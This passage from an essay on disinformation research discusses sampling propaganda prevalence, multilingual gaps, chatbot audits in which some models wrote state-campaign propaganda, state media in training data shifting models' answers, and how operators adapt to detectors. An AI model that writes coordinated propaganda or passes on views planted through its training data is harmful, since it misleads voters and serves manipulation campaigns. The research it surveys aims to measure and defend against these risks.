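The labelling is feasible. Science Feedback's project labelled 12,000 posts in each round, though it spread them over 24 combinations of platform and country. On LinkedIn, it estimated a prevalence of 1 percent, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, so it could not have distinguished the rise in this example from chance. Getting random samples is harder than finding people to read the posts. The team asked all six platforms for a random sample, citing European law, and only LinkedIn supplied one.

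The example's most generous assumption is that the labels are correct, because the text of a post rarely shows whether an operation was behind it. A trend study based on text alone would track propaganda and falsehood from every source, including real supporters.

### Volume and languages

The volume of material is often cited as a reason for automation, but it is a better reason to automate the search for individual operations than to automate estimates of prevalence. A random sample would probably miss individual operations, and at one item a minute, it would take more than 400 full-time readers to keep up with what the monitoring system of Quelle and colleagues collects. For estimating prevalence, the 7,700 posts in the example would be enough whether a platform carried a million posts a day or a billion.

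The range of languages is a more serious problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that models trained to recognise misinformation in one language often do badly in others, and that reliable data on its scale are scarce in many countries outside the United States. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies Mali and Ethiopia, argues that the shortage of training data in African languages may affect both what operators can do and how well anyone can defend against them. It is unclear which effect is larger. A model that writes poor Amharic is less useful to an operator, but the operator can hire a native speaker to correct its output, while a moderator may have to rely on equally poor software to check thousands of posts.

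Shapiro was sceptical that LLMs amplify propaganda but called for large multilingual audits of them in the public interest. He described existing work as mainly companies' private product research or one-off studies by computer scientists for other specialists. Such audits would suit machine-learning researchers. The weekly test by Quelle and colleagues uses only English prompts, although they expect models to be more compliant in many other languages. Because more and more of what people read comes from an AI system that answers each person differently, Shapiro also wanted them to be able to donate records of their own use, which would show what voters really ask.

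### The models as tools and as targets

Machine-learning researchers also have a particular responsibility, since propaganda operators use the models their field builds. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that combining language models with autonomous agents lets campaigns reach a new scale and precision. So far, exposed operations support the claim about scale better than the one about precision. But the argument from responsibility holds even if the worst forecast is wrong, provided that researchers can make the models harder to misuse without unreasonable effort or expense.

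There is some evidence that a model can help ordinary campaigners while refusing much of what a propagandist wants. In the control tests by Quelle and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Mini wrote posts for 96 percent of the harmless claims but 34 percent of those from state campaigns. Ministral 14B did so for 96 and 91 percent. Size did not explain the differences between models, which suggests that they come from developers' choices in training or filtering. One company's restrictions still achieve little alone, because operators can switch models.

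Propaganda can also influence what a model tells its users. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from collections of web text used to train LLMs. In the English collection, outlets under government editorial control accounted for 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all pages, which implies that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all pages. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump in these outlets' share of state media mainly to independent publishers blocking the software that collects the text.

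Smaller languages are much more exposed to state media. State media supplied 17.8 percent of the collection's Uyghur pages, and more than half of those, or about a tenth of all the Uyghur pages, came from controlled outlets. These pages may not all favour Beijing, because the classification also counts broadcasters funded by the US government, such as Radio Free Asia, as controlled.

State media can change language models' answers. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims, most of all when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to China's government, and that commercial chatbots described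 Chinese leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. A similar experiment on the Pravda network is still missing. Articles from a covert network would enter a model in the same way as state media published openly.

This argument for research depends more on machine-learning skills than the others do. Social scientists can survey voters without help, but few can train two versions of a model and compare what each learned.

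### Opponents who adapt

Detectors have rarely stayed effective for long. Da San Martino and colleagues explained in 2020 that most machine-learning methods assume that the data will not change in character and that nobody is trying to defeat them. Both assumptions are false in this field. Researchers also tend to build a detector after somebody has noticed a new tactic, so operators can use it freely in the meantime. Da San Martino and colleagues, some of whom build detectors themselves, conceded that the field's excellent published results might be "largely exaggerated". Bengio and colleagues cite a similar problem with fake-image detectors, which in one study performed about 50 percent worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the usual test sets.

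As one remedy, Da San Martino and colleagues proposed that developers attack their own detectors before operators do, and repair the weaknesses. They also proposed combining text analysis with network analysis. Language specialists had mostly trained programs to judge one text or account at a time, while network specialists had looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike. Hardly anyone had used text to find groups without labelled examples.

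Combining text and network detectors can reduce false alarms. Suppose that 1 percent of accounts are manipulative, and that each detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If either detector is used alone, only 15 percent of the accounts it flags will be manipulative. If the detectors' errors are independent, 77 percent of the accounts flagged by both will be manipulative, but only 81 percent of manipulative accounts will be caught instead of 90. The real gain would be smaller because the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Members of a fan club, for example, both write alike and share the same links. An operator would still have to disguise both wording and behaviour.

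Progress since 2020 has been partial. In their 2026 study of the German election, Schneider and colleagues grouped posts by meaning without labelled groups, but they used no information about the accounts.

### Censors, operators and politics

A tool that finds coordinated propaganda can also find coordinated dissent. Bolsover and Howard saw this danger in a paper submitted to a journal issue they edited in 2017. The paper aimed to predict protests from Twitter data on the grounds that protests cause disruption and damage property, although it acknowledged that most are legal. A government could use the same predictions to arrest the organisers. Software that looks for accounts sharing the same links within minutes could also identify activists, who do this too.

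Even a defensible use raises the question of who decides what counts as propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, and cites the list of domains that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. Few people outside Russia would object to excluding those sites, but another government's list might include its opponents' newspapers, and users of the resulting model could not easily tell.

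Researchers can reduce this risk by estimating how much manipulation there is, for example that 1.5 percent of posts are manipulative, without building detectors that flag individual accounts, which a censor could use as a list. Da San Martino and colleagues also wanted detectors to give reasons, especially where a platform might ban someone. Reasons help people who have been wrongly accused, but the operator of a manipulation campaign can also use them to work out what to change to avoid detection.

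That trade-off affects publication generally. Bolsover and Howard urged researchers to weigh the possible harm of publicising any predictive power they develop. An operator can learn from the ranking by Quelle and colleagues, for instance, which models most readily write propaganda. The harm is probably slight, because an operator could find this out with a few prompts. Without the ranking, developers and the public would have little basis for comparing models. Publishing the exact signals that expose a network still in operation would be much harder to justify. Random sampling methods are safer to publish, because an operator who knows how researchers draw the sample can keep posts out of it only by posting less.

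Bolsover and Howard's deeper objection was that a purely technical approach makes propaganda seem inevitable and distracts from the institutions behind it. They are right about detectors. No classifier would have removed the demand for a candidate like Călin Georgescu in Romania, and counting a governing party's hired trolls will not stop the party from hiring them. But they also thought technical knowledge was necessary for investigating propaganda, and some measurements directly concern its causes. Science Feedback found signs that 81 percent of eligible YouTube channels that repeatedly posted falsehoods were earning money there, compared with 90 percent of credible ones. A regulator can act on such a figure. Since July 2025, the European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, under which platforms promise to cut off such income, has been a benchmark for compliance with the Digital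 Services Act.

### Work that the arguments favour

The case for more research is strongest for studies that use repeated random samples. These studies provide evidence that both sceptics and alarmed observers need, remain useful when operators change tactics, and offer little help to censors. Platforms must supply the samples, so researchers may have to spend as much effort on legal requests as on software.

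Shared labels come next, because they let different teams test their methods on the same material. Da San Martino and colleagues complained that researchers often collected a dataset for one study, tested one detector on it and never used it again. The collection that Li and colleagues released is an example of a more durable resource. It covers many languages and includes a public record of how much control each government has over each outlet. However, it covers open state media, and nothing on that scale exists for covert accounts. New labels would be most useful if they covered recent campaigns in languages other than English and recorded where the labellers disagreed.

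Chatbot audits also deserve more effort, particularly if researchers repeat them on a schedule, publish the questions and scoring rules, and include accurate claims as well as false ones to expose models that avoid politics.

The case for building another detector tuned to one old dataset is weak, because its score would mostly reflect how well it recognised campaigns that Twitter had caught before operators had chatbots. Work on detectors is easier to defend when researchers test them on a campaign that began after the training data ended, on a different platform or in another language, and report how many ordinary users the detector would wrongly flag.
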